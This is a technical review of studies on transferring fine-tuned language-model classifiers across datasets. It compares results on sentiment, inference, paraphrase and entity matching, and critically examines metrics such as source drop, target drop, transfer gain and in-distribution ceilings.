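Yang and colleagues converted the labels of several target datasets. They counted Yelp ratings, which run from one to five, as positive above 3.5 and negative below it, and used the same cut-off to turn STS-B's similarity scores into "yes, a paraphrase" or "no". RTE normally has two labels, entailment and not entailment, but the example they print from it is labelled "neutral", so they seem to have renamed "not entailment" as "neutral". If so, a model trained on MNLI would be marked wrong whenever it answered "contradiction", even when the premise does contradict the hypothesis.

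The model answered in words, and Yang and colleagues took the most probable permitted label. They ran the base model and the fine-tuned models with different numbers of worked examples in the prompt, from zero up to six for tasks with two labels and up to seven for inference tasks. They therefore compared the fine-tuned models with the base model under both zero-shot and few-shot prompting, a stricter baseline than many studies use.

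The fine-tuned models consistently beat the base model on the paraphrase and inference targets. On SST-2 and Yelp, the best fine-tuned result matched the base model's. Fine-tuning also made the sentiment scores vary more with the number of worked examples in the prompt, so how well the fine-tuned model appears to do on sentiment depends partly on the prompt.

Llama 2 was already good at sentiment. On the Amazon reviews themselves and on a related set of Amazon food reviews, the fine-tuned models did slightly worse than the base model with examples in its prompt. Yang and colleagues suggest that overfitting or conflicting training data may be the reason. By contrast, increasing the PAWS training set from 2,000 to 4,000 examples raised accuracy on PAWS's own test set from 81.6% to 93.2%. A further increase to 6,000 helped little, and it slightly worsened results on some datasets in the study.

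Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with two text-generation tasks, summarising articles and generating questions. On these tasks, the fine-tuned models did worse than the base model on new datasets, however many examples the prompt contained. They think the difference may come from the output space. A classifier has a few permitted answers, which are the same in the source and the target, so what it learned about choosing between them still applies. The range of possible summaries is vast and changes from one dataset to the next.

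Their other results give the explanation some support. When they prompted models fine-tuned on classification to write a summary, the models mostly output classification labels and scored almost zero. With differently worded prompts, the model trained on Amazon reviews started producing summaries again, though it still failed at writing questions. So training on a fixed label set narrows what a model tends to output, which would help on a target dataset with the same labels and hurt on other kinds of task.

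But a limited output space can't explain the differences within classification, because sentiment, paraphrase and inference all have a limited output space. Sentiment has only two labels, yet it was the task with no gain. A simpler reading is that fine-tuning helped where the base model was weak and did nothing where it was already strong. Yang and colleagues list as a limitation that the reasons for the difference between classification and text-writing tasks "remain under-examined".

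Yang and colleagues also tried putting worked examples into the training prompts, which had helped with writing tasks but did not help with classification. Classifiers trained this way generally still beat the base model on new datasets, but they did worse than those trained with ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that the models learned to copy labels from the examples instead of basing them on the text.

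### A second study of the same datasets

Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro & Char*, took their datasets from Yang and colleagues but left out sentiment. They got a different result for paraphrases. Their main model was OLMo-1B, a small open model whose developers also released snapshots from its pre-training. Sun and Dredze fine-tuned several snapshots, each on 6,000 examples from one dataset, and ran a smaller set of tests with Llama-3-8B.

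On average across the OLMo snapshots, training on MNLI raised accuracy on the other inference datasets, which agrees with Yang and colleagues, but training on PAWS lowered accuracy on the other paraphrase datasets, which contradicts them. Llama-3-8B improved slightly at writing questions for new datasets but did not improve on the other tasks, including inference. The positive result for MNLI therefore comes only from Llama-2-7B and OLMo-1B, and neither paper shows it for Llama-3-8B, the newest of the three models.

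Sun and Dredze report changes as a proportion of the base model's score, and their formula for the average is

MRC = (1/N) × Σ [Perf_t(d) − Perf_base(d)] / Perf_base(d)

MRC stands for mean ratio of change. The model is fine-tuned on dataset t, and the sum is over the N evaluation datasets d other than t. Perf is accuracy for classification tasks and ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference text, for writing tasks. They used the formula mainly for transfer between different kinds of task. Models fine-tuned on classification lost 61.4% on average on the writing tasks, while models fine-tuned on writing changed by 0.3% on classification, which was not statistically significant.

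Dividing by the base score puts datasets of different difficulty on one scale, but it gives more weight to gains on datasets where the base model did badly. If accuracy rises from 20% to 40% on one dataset and falls from 80% to 60% on another, the average change in points is zero, but the relative changes are +100% and −25%, which average +37.5%. A dataset where the base model scored near zero can dominate the average, and if the base score is exactly zero, the relative change is undefined.

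That case came up in Sun and Dredze's own experiments, which compared ways of reading an answer out of the model. In free generation, the model has to produce the label itself within five tokens. In the label-probability method, they compared the model's scores for the permitted labels, much as Yang and colleagues did. The accuracies below are for the final pre-training checkpoint and its fine-tuned versions.

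| Dataset | Base, free generation | Base, label probability | Fine-tuned, free generation | Fine-tuned, label probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.0 | 0.327 | 0.786 | 0.792 |
| RTE | 0.0 | 0.241 | 0.658 | 0.660 |
| PAWS | 0.0 | 0.558 | 0.871 | 0.878 |
| STS-B | 0.0 | 0.964 | 0.775 | 0.744 |

The method used to read a model's answers barely changes the fine-tuned models' scores, but the base model's score depends heavily on it. On STS-B, the same two sets of weights show a gain of 77.5 points from fine-tuning (presumably on PAWS) with free generation, and a loss of 22 points with label probabilities. Sun and Dredze used label probabilities for their main experiments, which is fairer because free generation penalises the base model for not knowing the answer format.

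The base model's 0.964 on STS-B is odd, because Sun and Dredze say elsewhere that the base model performs randomly on the classification tasks, and its 0.327 on MNLI is about what guessing would give with three labels. The model may answer "no" to nearly every pair, and nearly all the converted STS-B pairs may have that label. The score from always choosing the most common label would settle this. If that score is also about 0.96, the 22-point loss shows that the model trained on PAWS had begun to answer "yes" sometimes, but it is little evidence of how well either model recognises paraphrases.

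### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies disagree mainly over PAWS. Both found gains from MNLI with at least one model, and both found that fine-tuning does little where the base model already does well. In Sun and Dredze's experiments, fine-tuning at the end of pre-training raised scores by 0.29 on average on datasets that the model had failed to learn during pre-training and did not change scores on the ones it had learned.

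The obvious difference is the models, since Llama-2-7B has about seven times as many parameters as OLMo-1B. Sun and Dredze's ratios for OLMo are also averages over snapshots from throughout its pre-training, including early ones when the model could do very little. These averages don't describe the finished model, although Sun and Dredze say that the amount of pre-training may not affect how the model responds to a new domain.

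They also prompted the models differently. Yang and colleagues tried several numbers of worked examples and plotted all the results, while Sun and Dredze used four. Four examples help the base model, which makes it harder to improve on than a zero-shot baseline. Yang and colleagues also used a much higher learning rate, 0.002 compared with 0.000005 for Sun and Dredze's Llama-3-8B, and a higher rate moves the weights further from their starting values.

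Both studies scored predictions by comparing label probabilities. Sun and Dredze used the first token of each label and accepted several spellings of it, such as "yes" with and without a leading space. These details could matter for a base model that assigns similar probabilities to the labels.

Neither study changed these things one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Scoring may be the first thing to check, since a single baseline ranges from 0 to 96% in the scoring table. Together, the two papers support only the conclusion that a model trained on MNLI often does better on other inference sets, while one trained on PAWS may or may not do better on other paraphrase sets.

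### Transfer from reviews to films and finance

*Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?* (Tran, Lahni and colleagues, July 2026) uses newer models and a wider gap between source and target. The researchers kept the language model fixed and used it only to turn each text into a list of numbers. They trained a small network on the lists from about 72,000 Yelp and Amazon reviews, labelled positive or negative. They then tested the classifier on SST-2 and on Financial PhraseBank, minus its neutral sentences.

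They were mainly interested in domain adaptation methods, which also use unlabelled target texts during training. Direct transfer, which uses none of these methods, had the following macro-F1 scores.

| Fixed language model | SST-2 | Financial PhraseBank |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding 0.6B | 0.878 | 0.309 |
| Qwen3-Embedding 4B | 0.928 | 0.632 |
| Qwen3-Embedding 8B | 0.918 | 0.421 |
| FinBERT | 0.856 | 0.902 |

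Every model transferred well from reviews to film sentences, but scores on financial news ranged from 0.309 to 0.902. FinBERT, a version of BERT with extra pre-training on financial text, did much better there than the far larger Qwen models. This suggests that pre-training on text similar to the target matters a lot, as Tran and colleagues conclude. They also point out that film and product reviews share an informal, opinionated style, while financial news is formal and full of company names.

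These numbers have no zero-shot baseline, because the small network has to be trained before it can give any answer. They can instead be compared with the score from always answering with the most common class. About 61% of the financial sentences are positive, so always answering "positive" gives an F1 of 0.76 for that label and 0 for the other, and a macro-F1 of 0.38. Always answering "negative" gives a macro-F1 of 0.28. The smallest Qwen model scored 0.309, which is below 0.38, so its transfer is negative by the most-common-class baseline. The same training gave 0.878 on SST-2.

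The results on the financial sentences call for a lot of caution, as the test set has only 93 sentences and each one is worth about a point of accuracy. The 8B row averages three runs, and results for that model varied between runs with a standard deviation of up to 0.118. Tran and colleagues also got 0.944 with the same 8B model when they adapted it first to SST-2 and then to the financial sentences, using the unlabelled test sentences in training. The drop from 0.632 to 0.421 between the 4B and 8B models is therefore not good evidence that bigger models transfer worse.

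FinBERT's score of 0.902 may not measure transfer. Tran and colleagues describe their FinBERT only as further pre-trained on financial corpora, but a widely downloaded version was also fine-tuned for sentiment on Financial PhraseBank, the target dataset. If they used that version, it had already been trained on sentences and labels from the target dataset.

Domain adaptation made little difference on SST-2. On the financial sentences, the best combination of methods raised the smallest Qwen model from 0.309 to 0.637, while one method lowered FinBERT from 0.902 to 0.796. With 93 sentences and mostly single runs, only the larger of these changes is likely to be meaningful.

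### A loss between two sets of science questions

Negative transfer can also appear between datasets that look almost interchangeable. Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth (2026), in *Frozen Factor or Spectral Band?*, trained small LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, and tested them on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions. In both datasets the model picks one of a few given answers, but the choices vary from question to question, so this is not strictly text classification.

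An ordinary LoRA adapter raised accuracy on OpenBookQA from about 42% to about 55%. The same kind of adapter lowered accuracy on ARC's easier questions from 70.92% to 67.59%. The base model was already much better at the easy ARC questions than at OpenBookQA, so its accuracy had less room to rise and more room to fall.

The main subject of the paper is what happens if one of the two LoRA matrices stays fixed during training. Its four variants give a range of results on the same target:

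| Adapter trained on OpenBookQA | OpenBookQA | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 42.20 | 70.92 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 54.97 | 67.59 |
| A fixed, dominant directions | 53.25 | 66.06 |
| A fixed, minor directions | 52.65 | 61.91 |
| B fixed, dominant directions | 44.65 | 71.91 |
| B fixed, minor directions | 42.55 | 69.90 |

"Dominant" and "minor" refer to which part of the original weight matrix the fixed matrix comes from. The two adapters with B fixed learned little of OpenBookQA and changed little on ARC-Easy. The three that learned OpenBookQA well got worse on ARC-Easy. An adapter that barely trains will show almost no transfer in either direction, so when a study reports "neutral" transfer, the adapter may have learned little.

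Results on the harder ARC questions were mixed. The base model scored 43.94%, and the four variants scored between 43.14% and 46.81%. In the opposite direction, from ARC-Easy to OpenBookQA, all four variants scored higher than the base model, at 45.20% to 49.78%. Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth present the transfer results as descriptive and ran no significance tests, and the 3.3-point loss is a small effect from one small model. The asymmetry is more striking, since the same two datasets showed a loss in one direction and a gain in the other.

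The scoring method mattered here as well. The base model's 42.20% on OpenBookQA comes from comparing the likelihoods of the answer texts. When Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth listed the options by letter and scored the letter, the base model got 76.60%. The adapter's 55% is 13 points above the first score but more than 20 below the second. When training and scoring both used the letter format, an ordinary adapter reached 81.17% after the same short training, so fine-tuning did help, but by about five points instead of 13.

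### Transferred classifiers and prompted current models

The strong prompted model is the baseline that has changed most since Yang and colleagues' experiments. *Cross-Dataset Bloom Question Classification* (Faraji, Molavi and colleagues, 2026) compares it directly with transferred classifiers. The task is to sort exam questions by Bloom's taxonomy, an educational scheme with six levels, from remembering facts to creating something new. The paper uses five datasets labelled by different people, one of which contains questions written by a language model, and converts all the labels to the revised version of the taxonomy.

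The table shows how BERT, fine-tuned on 80% of one dataset, performed on each of the other four. The scores are F1, averaged over the levels in proportion to how common each one is. The last row shows the scores for GPT-5, given an instruction and no examples.

| Fine-tuned on ↓ / tested on → | Yahya | Sangodiah | Mohammed | Gani | Scaria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahya | – | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
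| Sangodiah | 0.47 | – | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Mohammed | 0.46 | 0.37 | – | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Gani | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.59 | – | 0.52 |
| Scaria | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.60 | – |
| Nothing (GPT-5, zero-shot) | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Only one of the 20 transferred scores is above GPT-5's. The classifier trained on Sangodiah scored 0.76 on Gani, where GPT-5 scored 0.75. The average transferred score is 0.55, and GPT-5's average is 0.74. Mohammed, the worst source, is also the smallest dataset, with 126 questions, about 100 of them for training. But the classifiers trained on the two largest sources, with 1,200 and 1,838 questions, scored below GPT-5 on every target.

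The result clearly shows which of the two to use. It doesn't show that fine-tuning damaged BERT, because BERT has no zero-shot score for comparison. BERT dates from 2018 and is far smaller than GPT-5. A transferred checkpoint of a large current model might do much better, but Faraji and colleagues did not test one.

Adding examples and lists of typical verbs to the prompt raised GPT-5's scores to between 0.76 and 0.84. These scores are less reliable than the zero-shot ones because the examples came from the test dataset. Faraji and colleagues had the model classify every question in that dataset, which would include the examples shown in the prompt with their answers.

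A wider comparison suggests that prompted models cannot yet replace training on the target dataset's own labels. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) collected 46 English test sets from recent language-processing papers and replaced each paper's method with Jev, a model that takes a question with fixed options and returns a probability for each option. With a prompt and no training, Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of the 46. Most of those 12 published methods had not been trained on human labels for the task. On the 38 test sets where the published method had been trained on such labels, Jev matched it on four.

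Jev did best on questions with two labels, where it matched or beat the published method on five of six test sets, and it failed on all five test sets with more than 300 labels. Three prompted models from other companies showed a similar pattern. Šuppa and Kopčan then looked for the main reason in each of the 34 cases where Jev fell short. In 18 of them, they attributed it to a rule that the annotators followed but the label's name does not express. In one hate-speech dataset, for instance, "Incitement to Violence" covers posts that promote hate groups or in-group supremacy. Jev applied the label literally and gave it to 85 posts, while the human annotators had given it to 150.

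These comparisons use classifiers trained on the target dataset, whereas a transferred classifier has learned the rules of the source dataset's annotators. This gives it an advantage over a prompt if the target's annotators followed similar rules. Otherwise, it may confidently apply the wrong rules, and a prompt that gives only the label's plain meaning would be safer. The annotators' rules may be similar in the Sangodiah and Gani datasets, as Faraji and colleagues think the Sangodiah questions already cover much of the variety in Gani.

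Training and prompting can be combined. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, fine-tuned language models on several classification tasks at once, each with its own prompt, and found that the models improved somewhat on similar tasks that were not in the training. The models sometimes failed to follow the prompt, particularly when the texts were of a familiar kind but the question about them was completely new. For example, a model trained to label customer emails by topic might not follow a prompt asking which emails are rude. Mixing in general training on following instructions, if done well, reduced these failures and kept the gains.

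## The in-distribution ceiling and how to measure distance from it

The in-distribution ceiling is the target test score of the same base model fine-tuned on labelled target examples. The gap between this score and the transferred classifier's score shows how much better the classifier would have been with training data from the target, whereas a baseline shows only whether training on the source dataset helped.

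The ceiling is easy to confuse with the source in-distribution score, which model cards usually give. In the invented transfer matrix, the film-review model scores 93 on film reviews, but its ceiling on tweets is 82, the score of the model fine-tuned on tweets. Measuring the ceiling requires this second model, which may not exist yet.

### Source drop and target drop

Each of these two scores gives a way to measure a loss. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, define them as

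source drop = source in-distribution score − transferred score

target drop = in-distribution ceiling − transferred score

The transferred score appears in both, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other, which leaves

source drop = target drop + (source in-distribution score − ceiling)

The term in brackets measures how much harder the target is than the source for models trained and tested on the same dataset, so it does not depend on transfer.

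Calderon and colleagues illustrate this with a model trained on dataset A, which scores 90 on A and 75 on both targets, B and C. A model trained on B would score 80 on B, and one trained on C would score 70 on C.

| Target | Source score | Transferred score | Ceiling | Source drop | Target drop | Source score minus ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 90 | 75 | 80 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| C | 90 | 75 | 70 | 15 | −5 | 20 |

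The model's source drop is 15 points on both B and C. On B, 10 of those points are lost because B is harder than A, so training on B's own labels would recover only five. On C, the model trained on A already outperforms one trained on C.

The signs of the two drops give four possible scenarios, which Calderon and colleagues name as follows. The examples use their invented numbers.

| Scenario | Source drop | Target drop | Source score, transferred score, ceiling |
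|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | positive | positive | 90, 75, 80 |
| Observed | positive | negative | 90, 75, 70 |
| Unobserved | negative | positive | 70, 80, 90 |
| No challenge | negative | negative | 80, 95, 90 |

"Observed" and "unobserved" refer to whether a user would notice a problem. In the unobserved case, the score rises from 70 to 80 when the model moves to the new dataset, so nothing looks wrong, but a model trained on that dataset would get 90. Neither drop uses the base model's score, so neither shows whether transfer is positive or negative. A fine-tuned model can have a large target drop and still be far better than its base model.

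*Domain Adaptation for Large-Scale Sentiment Classification* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011) introduced an earlier form of the target drop, called the transfer loss. It is the error of a classifier trained on one kind of Amazon review and tested on another, minus the error of a baseline classifier trained on the second kind. Error is one minus accuracy, so the transfer loss equals the target drop when both classifiers use the same method.

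However, Glorot and colleagues used different methods for the two classifiers they compared. The baseline, trained on the target product, was always a simple linear classifier that recorded which words and word pairs a review contained. Their own system first learned better features from unlabelled reviews of all the product types. For each of the four target product types, one source product gave a negative transfer loss, meaning that their system beat the baseline although its labels came from a different product. They attributed this to the quality of the features. The comparison would have been cleaner if the baseline had used those features too.

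They also introduced a transfer ratio, which divides the transferred classifier's error by the target-trained classifier's error instead of subtracting one from the other, because they found the average transfer loss uninformative across many product types of different difficulty. If the target-trained classifier has a 5% error rate and the transferred one 10%, the loss is 5 points and the ratio is 2. With error rates of 20% and 25%, the loss is still 5 points, but the ratio is 1.25.

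### Results across seven tasks

Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark where every domain has enough labelled data to serve as both source and target. Three of its seven tasks involve classification: sentiment, natural language inference, and aspect-based sentiment, where the model marks the words that name a product feature and the opinion about it. The others are question answering and three text-writing tasks. The sentiment domains are five kinds of Amazon review plus airline reviews, and the inference domains are five genres from MNLI, such as fiction and telephone conversations.

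The study tested 21 models, 12 fine-tuned and nine prompted, on more than 14,000 domain shifts. That total counts each pair of domains separately for each model and training set-up. Six sentiment domains make only 30 source–target pairs, so the evidence is less broad than the total suggests.

The fine-tuned models' average loss depended heavily on the task. DeBERTa-large lost 2.1 points on sentiment, 1.5 on inference and 21.8 on aspect-based sentiment. Each figure is both the average source drop and the average target drop, which are equal when every domain serves as source and target equally often. The loss on a single pair could be much larger, with a target drop of up to 10.25 points for the same model on sentiment.

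This table compares the best fine-tuned model with two prompted models on the same three domains per task. Each cell gives the F1 score on the home domain, followed by the average score across domains. The prompted models received an instruction and four worked examples from the source domain. Their weights never change, so a shift means only that the examples come from a different domain than the text.

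| Task | Best fine-tuned model | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 95.5 / 91.7 | 92.1 / 92.9 | 95.2 / 94.7 |
| Inference | 91.0 / 89.0 | 72.9 / 71.7 | 87.0 / 86.0 |
| Aspect-based sentiment | 74.4 / 47.2 | 52.7 / 51.9 | 51.0 / 47.9 |

The fine-tuned model did best on all three tasks in-domain. Across domains, both prompted models beat it on sentiment and aspect-based sentiment, and it also lost on summarisation, one of the writing tasks. Llama 2 70B also beat it on cross-domain sentiment, scoring 93.9. On inference, the fine-tuned model stayed ahead in every domain.

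These scores come from only 200 test examples per target, so GPT-4's lead of 0.7 on aspect-based sentiment means little. The experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and none of the fine-tuned models had more than a billion parameters, so the results don't show how a fine-tuned checkpoint of a large current model would compare with the same model prompted.

The shifts were also mild by design. Within a classification task, every domain had the same share of each label, and Calderon and colleagues avoided pairs of datasets with different annotation guidelines. They expect larger losses when several things change at once. They tested this once, in question answering, by letting the share of unanswerable questions vary between domains from 5% to 40% instead of fixing it at 20%. For RoBERTa-large, the average drop rose only from 0.29 to 0.47 points, but the worst target drop rose from 2.53 to 10.55.

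With fine-tuned models, both drops were positive in more than half of the shifts for most tasks. This classic scenario would occur a third of the time if the three scores were ordered at random, because it covers two of the six possible orders. With prompted models, all four scenarios were common.

### Why the target drop is steadier

Calderon and colleagues recommend reporting both the source drop and the target drop, but they prefer the target drop if only one is available. On every task, the source drop varied more than the target drop across pairs of domains. For fine-tuned models on natural language inference, the standard deviation was 3.06 points for the source drop and 1.29 for the target drop. On the same task, transferred scores had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the ceilings and −0.28 with the source scores. The difference in difficulty between source and target explained 83%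 of the variation in source drop and only 6% of the variation in target drop.

These look like separate findings, but Calderon and colleagues prove that they are nearly the same fact. Let S be the source score, C the ceiling and X the transferred score. Then

Var(source drop) = Var(S) + Var(X) − 2 Cov(S, X)

Var(target drop) = Var(C) + Var(X) − 2 Cov(C, X)

When every domain serves equally often as source and target, S and C run through the same set of scores, so their variances are equal. Subtracting gives

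Var(source drop) − Var(target drop) = 2 [Cov(C, X) − Cov(S, X)]

The target drop therefore varies less than the source drop exactly when transferred scores follow the ceilings more closely than they follow the source scores. A difficult dataset tends to be difficult for every model, whatever data the model was trained on.

The target drop can be consistent and still be large. If every transferred model fell exactly 20 points short of its ceiling, the target drop would not vary at all. The case for preferring the target drop to the source drop is also weaker for sentiment, where their two standard deviations were 3.62 and 3.33 and the worst target drop for fine-tuned models was larger than the worst source drop.

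Calderon and colleagues therefore warn about *challenge sets*, collections of deliberately hard examples used to test robustness. Models score many points lower on them than on their home dataset, but much of that gap would remain even if the models were trained on similar examples. In their invented example with three datasets, the three shifts to a harder dataset have an average source drop of 15 points and an average target drop of 1.7.

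### Three in-distribution comparisons

The drawback of the target drop is that it requires training a second model on labelled target data. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) faced this problem in *WILDS*, when they assembled ten datasets in which the test data differ from the training data, for example because they come from other hospitals or users. They describe several ways to obtain an in-distribution score, three of which matter most for direct transfer. The example in the table is a classifier trained on 10,000 film reviews and applied to tweets.

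| Comparison | Train on | Test on | Extra labelling | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | 10,000 tweets | tweets | 10,000 tweets for training | none from the test data |
| Mixed-to-test | 8,000 film reviews and 2,000 tweets | tweets | 2,000 tweets for training | may put the ceiling too low |
| Train-to-train | 10,000 film reviews | other film reviews | none | mixes the loss from transfer with any difference in difficulty |

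The test-to-test comparison measures the ceiling as defined here. For it to be fair, there must be as many training examples from the target as the transferred model had from the source. Koh and colleagues never had that many target examples, so they did not use the test-to-test comparison for any of their ten datasets.

Mixed-to-test replaces some source training examples with target examples and keeps the total the same. The model has to fit both kinds of text, which may lower its target score compared with a model trained only on the target. When target examples are scarce, the source examples may instead raise the score. Koh and colleagues still find the comparison useful because it checks whether one model can handle both kinds of text. If it can't, better training on the source is unlikely to solve the problem.

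Train-to-train is the source in-distribution score, and subtracting the transferred score from it gives the source drop. This drop overstates the loss from the shift if the target data is harder than the source data. For example, a model trained to find wheat heads in photographs of European fields might be tested on North American ones. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the heads harder to pick out. Koh and colleagues, who give this example, accept train-to-train where it should make little difference, as with a dataset of computer code from thousands of repositories, divided at random into training and test repositories. Someone moving a classifier from film reviews to tweets can't assume the difference is small.

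On the wheat photographs, the mixed-to-test score was 63.3 and the transferred score was 49.6, a gap of 13.7 points. For their two English text datasets, toxic comments and Amazon reviews, Koh and colleagues instead compared the average score with the score for the worst-served group of comments or reviewers. Those gaps were 36.2 and 18.1 points, but they measure how unevenly one model performs, so they can't be read as drops in score on a target dataset.

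*WILDS* also selected its ten datasets because the performance losses were large. It left out Amazon reviews divided by product category and time, and Yelp reviews divided by user and time, because models lost little there. This agrees with the small average drops for sentiment in Calderon and colleagues' experiments, and suggests that the gaps in *WILDS* are larger than a typical user of a sentiment classifier would see.

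A transfer matrix avoids much of the extra work of measuring in-distribution ceilings. If researchers fine-tune a model on each of six datasets and test every model on all six, the diagonal of the matrix already contains all six ceilings.

### Transfer gain in entity matching

*Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Entity Matching* (Steiner, Peeters and Bizer, 2024) contains such a matrix. Entity matching means deciding whether two descriptions refer to the same thing, such as two shops' listings for one headset. The model receives both descriptions and the question "Do the two entity descriptions refer to the same real-world product?" and answers "Yes" or "No", so all six datasets share an output space.

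Four datasets contain products: Abt-Buy, Amazon-Google (mostly software), Walmart-Amazon and WDC Products. Two contain records of academic papers, DBLP-ACM and DBLP-Scholar. Steiner and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B, an open Meta model from 2024, on each of the six. The scores are F1, which suits the task because most pairs don't match.

| Fine-tuned on ↓ / tested on → | Abt-Buy | Amazon-Google | Walmart-Amazon | WDC | DBLP-ACM | DBLP-Scholar |
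|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 56.57 | 49.16 | 42.04 | 53.36 | 85.52 | 67.69 |
| Abt-Buy | **87.34** | 59.16 | 60.39 | 66.07 | 79.60 | 42.89 |
| Amazon-Google | 67.48 | **50.00** | 44.73 | 39.53 | 76.28 | 60.89 |
| Walmart-Amazon | 86.24 | 60.41 | **65.65** | 57.80 | 71.71 | 51.19 |
| WDC | 81.78 | 52.29 | 53.74 | **69.19** | 74.52 | 67.40 |
| DBLP-ACM | 58.02 | 49.66 | 40.82 | 39.63 | **97.42** | 79.56 |
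| DBLP-Scholar | 65.71 | 46.22 | 42.35 | 52.00 | 96.70 | **92.95** |

Between product datasets, 11 of the 12 transfers were positive. From products to academic papers, all eight were negative, with an average drop of 11.05 points, though one drop was only 0.3 points. From academic papers to products, half were positive and half negative.

To express how much of the possible improvement a source delivers, Steiner and colleagues define the transfer gain:

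transfer gain = (transferred score − base score) / (ceiling − base score)

A model trained on WDC and tested on Walmart-Amazon scores 53.74, compared with 42.04 for the base model and 65.65 for a model trained on Walmart-Amazon. Transfer adds 11.70 points to the base score and training on Walmart-Amazon adds 23.61, so the gain is 11.70 / 23.61, or about 50%. The target drop is 11.91 points, so transfer can be clearly positive and still achieve only half the improvement that training on the target dataset would. A gain of 0% means the transferred model is no better than the base model, 100% means it matches the ceiling, and a negative gain normally means negative transfer.

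On average, Llama 8B had a transfer gain of 59% between product datasets and 62% between the two datasets of academic papers. GPT-4o mini had much higher base scores and a transfer gain of only 15% between product datasets. Steiner and colleagues report a gain of 66% for GPT-4o mini on the academic papers, but the gain calculated from the scores in their matrix is 24% in both directions.

Two larger models, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o, were fine-tuned on WDC only, so they have no ceilings on the other datasets and their transfer gains there can't be calculated. GPT-4o improved from 81.64 to 87.07 on WDC, but it improved on only one of the three other product datasets. Llama 70B got worse on WDC, falling from 75.19 to 72.66. The transfer gain formula fails in this case because the ceiling is below the base score, which makes the denominator negative. Another fine-tuned version that scored 74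 on WDC would also be worse than the base model, yet its transfer gain would be −1.19 / −2.53, or +47%.

### Averaging transfer gains

The percentages that Steiner and colleagues report for each source dataset are averages over several targets, and the way they average them matters a great deal. They describe the figure as the average of the transfer gains. Their numbers show that they added up the improvements first and divided afterwards. For Llama 8B trained on Abt-Buy and tested on the other three product datasets, the numbers are:

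| Target | Improvement from Abt-Buy training | Improvement from the target's own training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon-Google | 10.00 | 0.84 | 1,190% |
| Walmart-Amazon | 18.35 | 23.61 | 78% |
| WDC | 12.71 | 15.83 | 80% |
| Sum | 41.06 | 40.28 | 102% |

The reported figure of 102% is the ratio of the sums. The mean of the three ratios is about 449%. Almost all the difference comes from Amazon-Google, where training on the target's own data improved the score by only 0.84 points, and dividing by that gain gives a very large ratio. Without Amazon-Google, both methods give 79%.

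The ratio of sums is the better choice here, but 102% is misleading too. A reader could conclude that training on Abt-Buy is as good as training on each target, when the model reached only about four fifths of the improvement on two of the three targets. The overall 59% is also a ratio of sums, taken over all four source datasets. The mean of the four sources' percentages would be 67%.

### Scoring above the ceiling

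The in-distribution score is only loosely a "ceiling", because a transferred model can exceed it. In the Amazon-Google column, Llama 8B scored 50.00 after training on 9,167 labelled pairs from Amazon-Google and 60.41 after training on 8,193 pairs from Walmart-Amazon, a target drop of −10.41. Three of the five transferred models beat the model trained on the target; the other two of these were trained on Abt-Buy (59.16) and WDC (52.29).

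The most likely reason is that the Amazon-Google training went badly. The dataset can be learned, since GPT-4o mini improved from 59.20 to 80.25 on it after training on the same pairs. The Llama model trained on it also did worse than the base model on WDC, scoring 39.53 compared with 53.36. Steiner and colleagues used the default training settings and reported one score per model, so another run or a different learning rate might have given a much higher score.

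The transfer gain depends heavily on the ceiling. With the measured ceiling, the Walmart-Amazon model's gain on Amazon-Google is 11.25 / 0.84, or about 1,340%. If training on Amazon-Google had reached 70, the same transferred score would have given a gain of 54%.

The ceiling is the score from one training run on the target's data, so it can be lower than the best score the model could achieve. Training on another dataset might give a higher score if that dataset is larger, has more reliable labels or includes more of the difficult cases.

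### What moves a ceiling

The in-distribution ceiling changes with the training data. Steiner and colleagues trained Llama 8B on several versions of WDC and tested each resulting model on the same 4,500 pairs.

| Training data | Number of pairs | F1 on WDC |
|---|---|---|
| Small set | 2,500 | 69.19 |
| Medium set | 6,000 | 67.45 |
| Large set | 19,835 | 72.13 |
| Small set without pairs where GPT-4o mini disagreed with the label | 2,006 | 73.92 |
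| Only the pairs from the small set that GPT-4o found "interesting" | 608 | 72.37 |
| Small set plus pairs resembling the model's earlier mistakes | 5,000 | 74.37 |

Any of the six scores, which range from 67.45 to 74.37, could serve as the ceiling. The number of pairs alone is a poor guide to the score, since 608 chosen pairs gave a slightly higher one than 19,835 unselected pairs. Each score comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

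The choice of ceiling affects how good a transferred model looks. The model trained on Abt-Buy scores 66.07 on WDC, 12.71 points above the base model. Its transfer gain is 90% if the ceiling is 67.45 and 60% if it is 74.37.

To compare sources fairly, the ceiling model should be trained on about as many target examples as the source model had training examples. For a practical decision, it should be trained on as many as the user could label, since someone who can label only 300 comments gains little from knowing what 20,000 would achieve.

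*Label noise*, meaning wrong labels, matters in both training and test data. Removing the training pairs where GPT-4o mini disagreed with the label raised the WDC score by 4.73 points, although Steiner and colleagues acknowledge that this may also have removed some correctly labelled pairs. Wrong test labels lower even a perfect classifier's score, to 95% if 5% of the labels in a two-way test set are wrong.

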